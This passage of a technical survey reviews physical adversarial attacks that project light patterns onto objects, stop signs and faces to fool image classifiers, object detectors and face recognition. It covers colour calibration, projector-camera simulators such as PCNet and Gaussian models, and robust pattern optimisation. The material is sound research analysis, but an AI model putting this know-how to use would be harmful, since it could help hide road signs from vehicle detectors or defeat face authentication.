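OPAD's model includes this variation across the scene. Gnanasambandam and colleagues adapted the model from *Making One Object Look Like Another* (Grossberg, Peri and colleagues, 2004), which describes how to project light onto an object to make it look like a different one. According to that paper, a suitable projection has to account for reflectance that varies over the object, room lighting, the colour responses of both devices, the fall-off of light towards the edges, and the equipment's non-linear response.

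The model has two stages. The projector first turns a pixel value f into light through a response curve M, with one curve for each colour channel. These curves belong to the projector and do not depend on the scene. The surface and the camera then turn that light into the recorded colour g at each position u:

g(u) = V(u) M(f(u)) + b(u)

The offset b(u) is the colour under ambient light alone. V(u) is a 3×3 matrix that converts the projector's red, green and blue light into changes in the camera's three readings. For the red paint in the earlier example, b is (0.18, 0.03, 0.03), and V has 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

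Real matrices have other entries as well, because the colour filters of cameras and projectors overlap. Nayar and colleagues derive each entry from the physics:

V_KL = ∫ w_K(λ) ρ(λ) q_L(λ) dλ

In the integral over wavelength λ, w_K is the spectrum emitted by the projector's channel K, ρ is the fraction of light the surface reflects, and q_L is the sensitivity of the camera's channel L. Suppose the camera's green sensor responds to the projector's red light at 20% strength. A full red beam on the red paint then adds 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12, to the green reading, more than the 0.10 that a full green beam adds. An attacker who treated the channels separately would get the green badly wrong. On a screen of strongly coloured squares, Nayar and colleagues found a large overlap between the projector's red and the camera's green at every square they examined.

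Calibrating the model for a scene takes six photographs. Some pairs of them differ only in one projector channel, so subtracting one from the other removes the ambient light and leaves the effect of that channel on all three readings. This gives V up to a scale for each channel. To find the response curve, one could photograph all 256 levels in turn. Gnanasambandam and colleagues, following Grossberg and colleagues, use a ratio instead. After separating the channels, they compute

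n = (g − g₁) / (g₂ − g₁)

where g₁ and g₂ are the readings at two known grey levels. Suppose that these two levels emit 0.1 and 0.3 and that a third emits 0.2. On the red paint in ambient light of 0.3, the red readings are 0.24, 0.36 and 0.30. On white lettering with a reflectance of 0.9, they are 0.36, 0.54 and 0.45. In both cases n is 0.5, because reflectance and ambient light cancel. Readings from differently coloured surfaces can therefore be pooled, and one photograph of a pattern containing all 256 levels is enough to fit the whole curve.

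### Keeping the pattern within the projector's range

The attack starts from the grey-lit image g₀ = V M(f₀) + b, where f₀ is the uniform grey. It looks for a change η to that image which makes the classifier favour the target label, subject to two limits:

‖η‖ < α and η ∈ Ω

Ω = { V M(f₀ + δ) − V M(f₀) : 0 ≤ f₀ + δ ≤ 1 }

The number α limits how far the image may change. The change to the projector's input is δ, and the set Ω contains every change that the projector can produce. After each step of an ordinary digital attack, the program converts the desired image into projector values, clips them to the allowed range and converts them back into an image.

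Suppose a step requires 0.2 more blue on the red paint, starting from the grey base. The blue beam would have to rise from 0.5 to 2.5, but it is clipped at 1, so the actual gain is only 0.05. The next step starts from that achievable image, so the optimisation can make up the difference elsewhere. If the attacker instead converted the digital attack only after finishing it, much of the computed change could be lost. Huang and Ling add that even a perfect inverse of the project-and-capture process would not prevent this. When Gnanasambandam and colleagues left Ω out of an attack on a cardigan, the pattern contained colours that the projector could not produce.

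In practice they narrow the range further, to the middle of the response curve. Near the top, a small change in input produces a large change in light, which makes predictions unstable. Near the bottom, a small change in the reading produces a large change in the estimated input.

To test whether this detail matters, they compared the model with ALPA's single colour correction. They attacked a real book with each method, aiming for 15 randomly chosen wrong labels and using the same classifier and number of optimisation steps. ALPA compares faces, so they replaced that part with the classifier's loss, leaving the calibration as the only difference. OPAD succeeded for 10 of the 15 labels and the single correction for 3.

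OPAD also succeeded on all three of the labels that the single correction reached, so the results differed on seven labels, each time in OPAD's favour. If the two calibrations were equally good, all seven differences would favour the same method only about once in 64 tries. This is fairly strong evidence that OPAD works better on this book. But a printed cover has many colours close together, which is the hardest case for a single correction, and the gap might be smaller on a forehead. The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from V varying over the surface and how much from other parts of the model.

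There is less evidence about patterns projected without compensation. Gnanasambandam and colleagues show one example, in which the classifier kept the correct label, but the 15-label test only compares two kinds of compensation with each other.

Earlier work on display provides independent evidence that this kind of model can reproduce colours. In a greyscale test, Nayar and colleagues projected flat grey images onto a screen with dark squares. The typical error exceeded 60 grey levels in some cases without compensation, and was below 3 with it. Compensation also worked for darker greys on the strongly coloured screen, but at a grey level of 200 the projector lacked the power to produce the required colours in many places.

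Using a separate response curve for each channel can also be wrong. Seime and Hardeberg compared the brightness of a projector's white with the summed brightness of its red, green and blue. The two differed by 0.33% on the LCD projector and by 56% on the DLP projector, whose colour wheel had a clear segment that added white light. *Color management of four-primary digital light processing projectors* explains that such devices accept ordinary RGB values and convert them internally to four channels, so the usual colour models fail. Nayar and colleagues nonetheless describe their model as a reasonable approximation for the DLP projector they used. The size of this error in an attack therefore depends on the projector, and a result from an LCD projector may not carry over to a DLP one.

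### Exposure, shine and bounced light

ALPA and OPAD do not model a camera that adjusts its own exposure. When a bright projection appears, such a camera may shorten its exposure and darken the entire frame, including parts the projection does not reach. Pixel values can then fall below their level under ambient light alone, even though no surface has become darker. SLAP's measurements include some of this adjustment, but Lovisotto and colleagues made them by projecting one uniform colour at a time onto the sign. A pattern of mixed colours may result in a different exposure.

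Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested a related change, in camera sensitivity. They computed a pattern for a stop sign with the camera's ISO at 800, then photographed the sign at ISO settings from 200 to 3200. The attack failed only at 3200, where many pixels had saturated. On this one sign, the attack withstood fairly even brightening or darkening of the image but failed because of saturation.

Shiny surfaces cause a different error. Nayar and colleagues define reflectance for the camera's viewing direction, so each V is strictly valid for only one viewpoint. This hardly matters on matt paint. A glossy object, however, reflects part of the projector's light like a mirror, producing a bright spot that moves when the camera moves. The spot can also saturate the pixels it covers, leaving V nearly singular, so the projector can barely change some colours there. Gnanasambandam and colleagues name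 an apple and a bright red shirt as difficult targets for such reasons. In their targeted attacks, all 16 attempts on a cardigan succeeded, compared with 4 of 16 on a mug, a difference they attribute mainly to the surfaces.

All three models also calculate each point's colour only from the light aimed at that point. They leave out light that bounces from one part of a face to another, such as from the cheek to the side of the nose. A complete model would need an entry for every pair of projector and camera pixels, or about 147 billion entries for the 800×600 projector and 640×480 camera that Nayar and colleagues used. Learned models such as Huang and Ling's PCNet and the later GS-ProCams instead approximate such effects from sample photographs.

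### How long a calibration lasts

The parts of a calibration go out of date at different rates. The response curve M stays valid until someone changes the projector's settings or the lamp ages. V stays valid until the object, the projector or the camera moves. The offset b changes with the daylight, such as when a cloud passes. In OPAD's model, one new photograph is enough to recompute b, so a change in daylight is the easiest to measure.

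Measuring the change does not restore the lost contrast, though. If the ambient light on the red paint rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the grey-lit red reading rises from 0.48 to 0.66, but the pattern can still raise or lower it by only 0.30. The largest possible change therefore drops from 63% of the grey-lit reading to 45%.

SLAP's network models the projector, surface, camera and room light together, so a change in any of them can make it inaccurate. Lovisotto and colleagues fitted a new network for each light level. When they reused their 120-lux indoor patterns outdoors shortly before sunset, also at about 120 lux, the attack worked about as well as it had indoors. They conclude that an attacker could prepare patterns for several light levels in advance. But the test covered only one light level, and the sign and its distance from the projector stayed the same.

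None of the three attacks updates its calibration during projection. Display researchers have a simple way to do this, in which a camera watches the surface and the system corrects the projected image after every frame. Nayar and colleagues write it as

Ĩ(t+1) = Ĩ(t) + α(I(t) − M(t))

In this formula, I is the desired image, M is now the measured image, Ĩ is the image sent to the projector, and α is a gain between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5 and a linear projector and camera, the error on the red paint would halve in about 2 frames in the red channel but in about 14 frames in green and blue, because the paint reflects little of those colours. The method cannot correct an error that requires more light than the projector can produce. The same group later reported, on Columbia University's *Project Anywhere* page, an algorithm that updates the calibration in real time as the scene changes.

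## Learned models of the path from projector to camera

Most of the calibrations described so far handle geometry and colour in separate steps. SPAA, CAPAA and VIPA replace both steps with a simulator, a single model that takes the pattern fed to the projector and predicts the whole camera image. The attacker joins the simulator to the classifier, so that one differentiable function maps the pattern to the label.

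Let ℒ be the loss that the attacker wants to reduce, such as the probability of the correct label, and Î the simulated camera image. By the chain rule, the gradient of ℒ with respect to the pattern x is

∂ℒ/∂x = (∂Î/∂x)ᵀ ∂ℒ/∂Î

The classifier supplies ∂ℒ/∂Î, how the loss changes with each camera pixel, and the simulator supplies ∂Î/∂x, how each camera pixel changes with each projector pixel. Measuring ∂Î/∂x on real equipment would take the 196,608 captures per step mentioned earlier. For SPAA, Huang and Ling captured 500 images in about three minutes. At that rate, one step would take almost 20 hours, and the 50 steps of their attack would take about 41 days. With a simulator, they computed 33 patterns in 34 seconds.

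Searching over x directly also keeps the attack within the projector's range, because the projector can display any x between 0 and 1. When Huang and Ling instead attacked a photograph of a bucket digitally, part of the pattern fell in the bucket's shadow, where the projector could not reproduce it.

### The light transport matrix and DeProCams

Graphics researchers were simulating projected light well before anyone used it for attacks. Their most complete description is the light transport matrix T:

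c = T p

In the equation c = Tp, p lists the light leaving every projector pixel, and c lists the light arriving at every camera pixel. Each entry of T is the fraction of one projector pixel's light that reaches one camera pixel by any route, so the matrix accounts for shadows, shiny reflections and light that bounces between surfaces. The model is also easy to differentiate, because gradients pass from c back to p through multiplication by Tᵀ. Measuring every entry of T is difficult. *DeProCams* (Huang and Ling, 2020) cites a method that took two hours even though it chose its test patterns adaptively. Using the matrix also requires calibrating how the projector converts pixel values to light, because the model is linear in light but not in pixel values.

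DeProCams avoids the full matrix by assuming that most of the light at each camera pixel came straight from one projector pixel. The model stores a depth for every camera pixel. From these depths it computes which projector pixel lights each point and which way the surface faces, then renders a rough shaded image that a neural network refines. Training adjusts the depths and the network together until the predictions match real photographs. The method needs no measured depths, but someone must calibrate the lenses and positions of both devices beforehand, and the camera must stay in place.

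Huang and Ling compared DeProCams with a method that handles alignment and colour separately, using structured light for the alignment and a fitted colour function at each pixel. They also tested CompenNet++, an earlier network that learns a flat warp and a colour correction together. The table gives the average error in predicted images over 23 set-ups, counting only the areas that structured light could measure.

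| Training images | Separate steps | CompenNet++ | DeProCams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 0.074 | 0.082 | 0.059 |
| 250 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.052 |
| 500 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.051 |

DeProCams was barely better than the separate steps with 50 images, but its error was about a third lower with 500. CompenNet++ did worse than the separate steps until it had 500 images, so learning geometry and colour jointly does not fully explain the improvement. Modelling depth, shading and shadow explicitly probably matters more. Over the whole image, the separate steps did far worse (0.235 against 0.088 with 50 images), because they cannot match projector pixels to camera pixels where structured light fails. All these figures measure image prediction, and predicting the image more accurately does not necessarily make an attack more successful.

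### PCNet

PCNet, the simulator in SPAA, predicts the photograph from the projected pattern. Its two-part design comes from CompenNet++, but the version of CompenNet++ used to correct projections works in the opposite direction.

The network has three inputs:

- x, the projector pattern, at 256×256 pixels
- I_s, a photograph of the scene under plain grey light, which represents both the objects and the room lighting
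- I_m, a mask of the camera pixels that receive light directly from the projector

To make the mask, Huang and Ling photograph the scene under two shifted checkerboards. Direct light at a point turns on and off as the squares move, while bounced light stays nearly constant, so they can separate the two. The model outputs Î_x, the predicted photograph of the scene under the projected pattern.

The first part, WarpingNet, produces a grid Ω that maps each camera pixel to the position in x from which to read a colour. It starts with an affine map, adds a thin-plate spline like the one Zhou and colleagues fitted to a car, and then uses a small network to adjust individual positions. Nobody has to mark control points, because training adjusts the grid to best reproduce the photographs. Interpolating between neighbouring pixels keeps the warp differentiable.

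If φ(x, Ω) is the warped pattern and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, then

w = φ(x, Ω) ⊙ I_m

rough shading = w ⊙ I_s

The mask sets the pattern to zero in shadow. Multiplying by the photograph only crudely imitates how a surface multiplies light. The red paint from the colour calibration example reads (0.48, 0.08, 0.08) under half-strength grey. If the projector raises blue to full, the rough shading is (0.24, 0.04, 0.08), whereas the simple colour model gives (0.48, 0.08, 0.13).

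The second part, ShadingNet, corrects such errors. It passes I_s, w and the rough shading through convolutional layers, each of which combines neighbouring pixels, so it can approximate blur and some bounced light. A short separate branch carries I_s to the output, so the rest of the network only has to learn how the pattern changes the photograph.

Huang and Ling train PCNet on 500 pairs of projected patterns and photographs. The loss adds the absolute difference at each pixel to a term based on SSIM, a similarity index that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Training runs for 2,000 steps of 24 pairs each and takes about 6.5 minutes on three graphics cards. Every new scene needs its own network.

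Removing both the mask and the rough shading from PCNet made its predictions less accurate. On 200 colourful patterns in each of 13 set-ups, the average ΔE (perceived colour difference) between the predictions and the real photographs rose from 3.07 to 3.39, and the L2 error (difference in pixel values) rose from 10.5 to 12.0. Both versions kept the learned warp, so the test doesn't show how much PCNet adds to simple alignment.

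An L2 error of 10.5 is also large compared with the attacks, which changed the photographs by 6.3 to 11.8 on average on the same measure, so the simulator can be wrong by about as much as the whole change it should predict. The error is probably smaller during an attack, because the patterns stay close to grey and I_s already shows the scene under grey light. Huang and Ling also require a confidence of 0.9 in simulation, which leaves some margin for error. They acknowledge visible differences between the simulated and real photographs, and list sensitivity to room lighting as a limitation.

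### The Gaussian model

PCNet has no 3D description of the scene. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GS-ProCams*, developed a simulator that does, originally for projecting images onto objects, and Han and colleagues use it in *VIPA*. It represents surfaces as a collection of flat, soft-edged discs called 2D Gaussians. With u and v as scaled distances from a disc's centre along its two axes, its density falls off as

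G(u, v) = exp(−(u² + v²)/2)

Each disc has a position, rotation, size and opacity. It also has an albedo, the fraction of each colour it reflects, and a roughness, which determines how widely it spreads reflected highlights.

To render a camera pixel, the program follows a ray into the scene and combines the discs it crosses, from front to back. If α_i is the opacity of disc i where the ray meets it, the disc's weight is

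W_i = α_i × (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_{i−1})

A front disc with an opacity of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8, and a disc behind it with an opacity of 0.5 gets 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. The program uses these weights to combine the discs' depths, albedos and roughnesses. The combined depth gives the position of a surface point x_s, and the depths around it give n_s, the direction the surface faces. The program then treats the projector as a pinhole camera to find x_p, the projector pixel that lights the point. The same fit therefore calibrates both geometry and colour.

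The light arriving at the point is

L_in(x_s) = κ * (G_p · [x(x_p)]^γ_p)

The exponent γ_p converts the pixel value into light, and G_p is the projector's power, or gain. The symbol * stands for convolution with κ, a 5×5 grid of weights that blurs the light as the projector's lens does. The light leaving towards the camera is

L_out(ω_o, x_s) = f · L_in · (ω_p · n_s)

The reflectance function f depends on albedo, roughness and the directions of light and view. It adds a matt part, equal to the albedo divided by π, to a shiny part that changes with the viewing angle. The product ω_p · n_s is the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the direction the surface faces, so light arriving at 60° contributes half as much as light arriving head-on. *VIPA* prints the camera's direction ω_o in this product, but Deng and colleagues use the projector's direction ω_p, which is physically correct.

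The camera then records

Î = clamp((L_out + L_amb)^(1/γ_c), 0, 1)

where γ_c describes the camera's brightness curve and the clamp cuts off values outside its range. L_amb represents the room light and can vary with the viewing direction.

Suppose G_p is chosen so that a full beam arriving head-on at matt paint returns light equal to the albedo. Suppose also that both exponents are 2.2 and blur is ignored. A pixel at half its maximum value then emits 0.22 of the full light. On red paint with an albedo of 0.6 in the red channel, lit at 60°, L_out is 0.6 × 0.22 × 0.5, or about 0.065. If L_amb is 0.18, the projection raises the red reading from 0.46 to 0.53.

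Han and colleagues photograph the scene from 18 viewpoints. At each one they project black, white, grey, a calibration pattern and a colour pattern that differs between viewpoints, which gives about 90 photographs. The black projection helps separate room light from the projector's light, because L_in is then close to zero. They chose 18 viewpoints as a compromise, because with too many the software that works out the camera positions may fail to match the distorted patterns. Training adjusts the discs and the projector's gain, exponent and blur together over 20,000 iterations, which takes about 15 minutes per scene.

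L_amb does not depend on the pattern, so the model cannot properly represent projector light that bounces from one surface to another. According to Deng and colleagues, fitting the model attributes some of this light to L_amb and the albedo. In a test on synthetic scenes, the albedo also included the projector's shadows, as if they were painted on the object. This does no harm as long as the projector and the object stay still.

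### Predicting a new camera position

Moving the camera changes both PCNet's warp and its reference photograph. *CAPAA* also uses a PCNet trained at one camera position, and Li and colleagues concede that their method depends on the camera's pose. An attacker could train a separate PCNet for each position, but none of them would predict the views in between. The Gaussian model can render those views because the camera's position is one of its inputs.

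| | PCNet, as used in SPAA | Gaussian model, as used in VIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Camera positions photographed | 1 | 18 |
| Photographs of training patterns | 500 | About 90 |
| Training time | 6.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Shadows | Measured mask | Learned from the photographs |
| Room light | Included in the grey-lit photograph | Separate term |
| New camera position | New photographs and training | Rendered by the existing model |

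The training times come from different computers, so they are only a rough guide.

Deng and colleagues tested how well the Gaussian model predicts new views in seven real scenes, with 25 unseen patterns at each viewpoint. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure in which higher values mean a closer match. The model scored 26.65 dB at viewpoints used in training and 26.10 dB at new ones, where the typical error was about 5% of the camera's range. DeProCams scored 25.12 dB at the new viewpoints, even though Deng and colleagues retrained it for each one.

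This advantage depended on the blur kernel κ. Without it, the Gaussian model scored only 24.14 dB at new viewpoints, below DeProCams, so modelling the blur mattered more than the change in camera position.

Deng and colleagues also reduced the number of training viewpoints but kept 100 textured training images. The score at new viewpoints was 26.19 dB with ten training viewpoints, 25.80 dB with four and 24.25 dB with two. On scenes like theirs, an attacker may therefore need access from only a few positions to build a usable simulator. However, *VIPA* averages the attack's loss over all 18 views, so this result doesn't show that four would be enough for the attack.

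None of these tests includes PCNet. *VIPA* compares complete attacks, which differ in both their simulators and how they compute the pattern, so its results do not show how much the Gaussian model alone contributes.

### Surfaces and movements that defeat the reconstruction

Dark objects are difficult to reconstruct because they reflect little of the projected light. Han and colleagues show a failed reconstruction of a basketball with deep brown and black areas. The model estimated the ball's reflectance inaccurately, and the ball's outline blended into its shadows, which left the shape incomplete or imprecise.

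A potted plant with dense leaves failed for a different reason. The leaves hide one another, and each viewpoint shows a different set of them. The reconstruction has to match the same piece of the calibration pattern across several photographs, and it may find no match where a leaf blocks one of the views.

Deng and colleagues add glass and very shiny surfaces to the list, because their appearance to the camera changes too much with the viewing angle. Objects with large differences in depth are also a problem, because the model applies the same blur at every distance.

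Both simulators, like the earlier calibrations, need the object to stay still. PCNet needs this for less time, since the whole SPAA procedure takes about 10 minutes. In *VIPA*, training takes 15 minutes and computing the pattern takes another 30 to 45, so the object has to stay still for at least 45 minutes, not counting the photography. Han and colleagues do not measure how much movement the attack tolerates, but they report that even a slight shift often meant restarting the experiment.

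## Computing a pattern that survives movement, new viewpoints and other classifiers

Once the attacker can predict the camera image for any pattern, they can optimise the pattern by changing it in small steps that lower a loss. If the loss uses one photograph and one classifier, the pattern may fit them so closely that it fails when a person turns their head, the camera moves or a different network processes the image. Researchers therefore compute the loss over many cases at once. Their methods differ mainly in which cases they include and how much computation they use for each.

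### The average loss and the averaged image

For impersonation, the loss ℒ is a distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a face recognition network represents faces. Let x be a photograph of the attacker, y a photograph of the person to impersonate, and Δx the change that the projection should make to x. Expectation over transformation (EOT) applies k transformations T_i to the attacker's face and minimises the weighted sum of the losses. Nguyen and colleagues write it as

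minimise Σᵢ wᵢ ℒ(Tᵢ(x) + Δx, y), subject to ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε

where the weights w_i add up to 1. The transformations move the face but leave the pattern where it is, which suits a person moving under a fixed beam.

The network has to process each transformed picture separately at every step. For ALPA, Nguyen and colleagues wanted to compute patterns while the subject was in front of the camera, so they blend the pictures into one and compute the loss on that:

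x_avg = w₀x + Σᵢ wᵢTᵢ(x)

minimise ℒ(x_avg + Δx, y), subject to ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε

ALPA also computes the loss on the original photograph, so each step takes two evaluations of the network instead of k. With 50 transformations, this would remove 48 of the 50 evaluations, but the experiments used k = 3, where it would remove only one of three. The paper reports no timings.

The shortcut is less accurate because the loss on an average picture is not the average of the losses. Suppose the attack works only if some feature of the picture equals 0, and the loss is the square of that feature. If two head positions give +1 and −1, the average of the two losses is 1, which correctly shows that the pattern fails in both positions. But if the feature is a weighted sum of pixels, the blended picture gives 0, and the optimisation would return a pattern that works in neither position. Real networks are more complicated,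 but a blend of faces rotated by up to 60° is also unlike any picture they process in use. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and consider the gain in speed worth it.

The original photograph is there to keep the pattern effective on a real face. ALPA multiplies its distance D by the distance D_avg for the blend, and the gradient of the product is

D ∇D_avg + D_avg ∇D

If D is 0.2 and D_avg is 0.8, the original photograph gets four times the weight of the blend, even though it is already the closer match. The product therefore gives more weight to whichever picture is easier, whereas a sum would weight both equally.

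Nguyen and colleagues show that patterns computed with the method keep the similarity score higher under shifts and rotations than patterns computed without it. They do not compare it with full EOT, so nobody knows how much accuracy the shortcut loses. Their transformations only shift, rotate and resize a flat photograph, so they cannot imitate a head turning sideways, which hides one cheek and brings new skin under the beam.

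### SLAP's loss, term by term

A stop sign stays still, so an attacker can compute the pattern in advance and has less need of a shortcut. For SLAP, Lovisotto and colleagues use full EOT and minimise

E[ J(f(t + m·P(x, w))) ] + λ‖P(x, w) − x‖ + TV(w)

Here x is the picture of the sign, w is the projection, and P is the colour model fitted to the real sign, so P(x, w) is the predicted appearance of the lit sign. The transformation m changes the lit sign's angle and size, and the computer then pastes it into a road photograph t. The network under attack is f, and E is the average over random choices of t and m. Unlike in ALPA, the transformation acts on the surface and the pattern together, because here the camera moves while the sign and projector stay in place.

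J is the detection score. For a sign classifier, it is the probability of "stop sign". An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes, and suppressing only one would leave the others, so J is the sum of the stop-sign probabilities of all the boxes.

The second term penalises differences in appearance between the lit and unlit sign, including plain brightening. The weight λ sets how strongly this penalty counts relative to hiding the sign.

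TV is the penalty on total variation, which favours smoother patterns. On SLAP's grid of 25×25 cells, a pattern with one black half and one white half side by side has 25 borders between cells of different colours. A black and white checkerboard has 1,200 such borders, so its penalty is 48 times as large.

The attacker has to choose three colour values for each grid cell, 1,875 in total. Lovisotto and colleagues keep each value between 0 and 1 by computing it as tanh(δ)/2 + 0.5 and optimising δ, which can be any real number. Clipping would also keep the values in range, but a clipped value has a gradient of zero, so the optimiser can stop updating it.

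They draw the simulated conditions from these ranges:

| Simulated change | Range |
|---|---|
| Viewing angle | Up to 30° either way, on both axes |
| Rotation within the image | Up to 5° either way |
| Size of the sign | 25 to 90 pixels |
| Brightness of the sign | Up to 13 levels either way, out of 255 |
| Aspect ratio | 4:3 to 16:9 |

The sizes cover a 3.6-fold range of distances, because an object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. The lower limit is the smallest size at which the networks detect an unaltered sign with high confidence, since an attacker gains nothing by hiding a sign that the networks already miss. The aspect ratio matters because detectors often squeeze a wide camera frame into a square, which makes the sign taller than it is wide.

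The brightness change applies only to the sign, which avoids Wang and colleagues' objection to brightening the whole image. At about 5% of the scale, it covers modest changes in exposure or daylight, but not the difference between a dim room and a bright one, for which Lovisotto and colleagues fitted separate colour models.

An average can look good even if the pattern fails completely in a few views. Lovisotto and colleagues partly correct for this by taking a second step on the 20% of batches with the worst results. The whole optimisation uses 30,000 synthetic images and takes less than 10 minutes on one graphics card for the YOLOv3 detector. At that speed, full EOT is practical for any target that stays still, and ALPA's shortcut makes sense mainly when the attacker cannot prepare.

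### Patterns on networks they were not made for

SLAP's loss includes only one network. In 2021 Lovisotto and colleagues tested whether the patterns also fooled the other networks in their study by running videos of the lit sign through each of them. The study used two object detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, and two sign classifiers, Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN. They also tested Google Vision, a commercial service whose internals they could not see. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the network being tested missed the stop sign. The two rows of averages are calculated from the published figures.

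| Pattern computed for | Tested on | 120 lux | 300 lux | 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | YOLOv3 | 98.7 | 32.0 | 0.1 |
| YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | 73.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN | 51.4 | 44.0 | 4.9 |
| Lisa-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | 6.8 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| YOLOv3 | Gtsrb-CNN | 0.0 | 2.5 | 32.5 |
| YOLOv3 | Google Vision | 100.0 | 72.3 | 23.7 |
| Average of all 12 pairs without Google Vision | | 33.5 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
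| Average of the four patterns on Google Vision | | 87.4 | 52.7 | 19.3 |

Transfer between networks was strongest at 120 lux and much weaker at 300 lux and above. At 120 lux, patterns made for either detector transferred well to the other but never fooled Gtsrb-CNN. An attacker who does not know the target network therefore cannot rely on transfer, even in dim light.

Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that patterns computed for more complex networks transfer better, because Mask R-CNN's pattern fooled YOLOv3 more often than YOLOv3's pattern fooled Mask R-CNN. Part of this difference is probably because Mask R-CNN was the hardest network to fool. Even its own pattern worked in only 14.0% of frames at 300 lux, compared with 96.5% for YOLOv3 with its own pattern.

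The 32.5% for YOLOv3's pattern on Gtsrb-CNN at 600 lux is odd, because the same pairing gave 0% in the dim room and Gtsrb-CNN's own pattern reached only 7.2% at 600 lux. Something other than the pattern, such as the floodlight used to brighten the sign, may have caused many of these errors.

The Google Vision results need similar caution. Lovisotto and colleagues tested only one frame per second and left out frames from beyond 6 m, where the service missed most signs without any attack. The published comparison has no miss rate for the unlit sign at closer range, so the attack may not have caused all of the failures. The service may have changed since, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform in 2026.

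### One pattern for several classifiers

An attacker can also put several classifiers into the loss and avoid relying on transfer between them. In *CAPAA*, Li and colleagues minimise, for untargeted attacks,

ℒ_adv = Σₖ ωₖ zₖ(Î)

Î is the camera image that the simulator PCNet predicts, z_k is classifier k's raw score for the correct label, and ω_k is that classifier's weight.

Targeted attacks need a larger safety margin. Li and colleagues describe a pattern that was meant to turn a teddy bear into a "rooster", for which a classifier might instead answer "hen" once the pattern is on the real object. They therefore divide the raw scores by a temperature T before converting them into probabilities, and maximise

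Σₖ ωₖ log softmax(zₖ,ₜ(Î)/T)

where z_k,t is the raw score for the wanted label. Suppose "rooster" leads "hen" by 6 points and no other label matters. The usual conversion gives "rooster" a probability of 99.8%, so there is almost nothing left to gain. With T at 4 the probability is only 82%, and the loss still rewards a wider lead.

Li and colleagues concentrate the pattern on the object because light on the background can disappear behind the object or leave the frame when the camera moves. They use Grad-CAM++, a method that estimates which parts of an image contributed most to a classifier's answer, and average its maps over the classifiers. At each step they multiply the gradient by the averaged map, so the pattern barely changes where the map's values are low.

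The tests covered 10 objects, three classifiers and seven camera settings: the original position, turns of 15° and 30° either way, and two changes of focal length. Every test was repeated with four limits on visibility. The table shows the averages for this method and for SPAA, the earlier method that attacks one classifier at a time.

| Attack | Classifiers in the loss | Attention map | Untargeted success | ΔE |
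|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | One | No | 64.68% | 3.43 |
| CAPAA, single classifier | One | Yes | 61.75% | 3.07 |
| CAPAA without attention | Three | No | 82.02% | 3.47 |
| CAPAA | Three | Yes | 82.02% | 3.05 |

The attention map did not raise the average success rate. It made the pattern less visible, lowering ΔE by about 12% for the same success rate. This is useful to an attacker, but the map was designed to improve the attack under camera movement.

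The joint loss appears to add 17 percentage points over SPAA, but the comparison seems to have put SPAA at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues consider it generous to SPAA, because each SPAA pattern had only one classifier to fool. Ten objects, seven camera settings and three classifiers make 210 trials at each visibility limit, yet no number of successes out of 210 gives the 68.73% published for SPAA at one of the limits. 433 out of 630 does, which implies that each of SPAA's three patterns was tested on all three classifiers. If so, two thirds of the trials tested SPAA patterns on classifiers they were not designed to fool. When Han and colleagues later tested SPAA on other scenes, apparently with each pattern facing only its own classifier, it performed about as well as CAPAA (58.33% against 56.89%). The advantage of the joint loss is probably that one pattern can attack all three classifiers,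 so the attacker need not know which of them is in use.

Li and colleagues call their method, CAPAA, "classifier-agnostic", but the term covers only the networks in its loss. On four networks that were in neither method's loss, CAPAA succeeded in 29% to 58% of trials, only 1.9 to 3.6 percentage points more than SPAA, so adding classifiers to the loss helped little against a new one.

A smaller test on a teddy bear gives some idea of how much success falls when the camera moves, which the overall average also does not show. For this test, Li and colleagues added a fourth classifier to the loss, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. CAPAA's average success over the four networks was 93.75% at the original camera position and 48.75% across several positions. For the vision transformer alone, it fell from 75% to 15%. One object is too few to generalise from,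 but a drop this large makes sense for a pattern optimised from only one viewpoint.

### Averaging over rendered views

In *VIPA*, Han and colleagues keep the sum over classifiers and also average over camera positions:

ℒ_adv = (1/18) Σᵢ Σₖ ωₖ zₖ(Î(x′, vᵢ))

Î(x′, v_i) is the image that the 3D Gaussian model renders for pattern x′ from viewpoint v_i. Targeted attacks use the same average with CAPAA's temperature-adjusted loss. This method is EOT with views rendered from different camera positions instead of transformed photographs. A 3D model can reveal the side of an object and move its highlights, which rotating a photograph cannot do. But the attack needs far more computation. With 30 steps, 18 viewpoints and three classifiers, it takes 540 rendered images and 1,620 classifier evaluations.

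Averaging could again hide a few views in which the attack fails. Separately checking the combination of view and classifier where the attack is weakest therefore helps decide whether the next step should strengthen the attack or make it less visible.

Han and colleagues measured the effect of the extra viewpoints by varying only their number. They had already dismantled the five scenes from their main experiment, so they built three new ones. As in the main experiment, they photographed each pattern from 20 viewpoints per scene that the optimisation had not used. Each success rate below is an average over three visibility limits, and the ΔE column is for the untargeted attacks.

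| Viewpoints in the loss | Untargeted success | Targeted success | ΔE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.74% | 10.18% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 68.52% | 20.74% | 1.53 |
| 9 | 79.26% | 29.44% | 1.56 |
| 12 | 82.78% | 38.89% | 1.59 |
| 18 | 90.93% | 51.48% | 1.62 |

This is the clearest evidence in these papers that optimising over more conditions makes a projected pattern more robust, because only the number of viewpoints changed. Targeted success rose fivefold and was still rising at 18 viewpoints, so adding more might increase it further.

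The patterns also became slightly more visible, with ΔE rising by 0.17, and a stronger pattern could have caused some of the improvement, though probably only a little. In Li and colleagues' experiment, SPAA's success rose by 24 percentage points when its ΔE rose by 2.4. At that rate, an increase of 0.17 would account for about 2 of the 40 points gained in untargeted attacks, although that experiment used different objects and classifiers.

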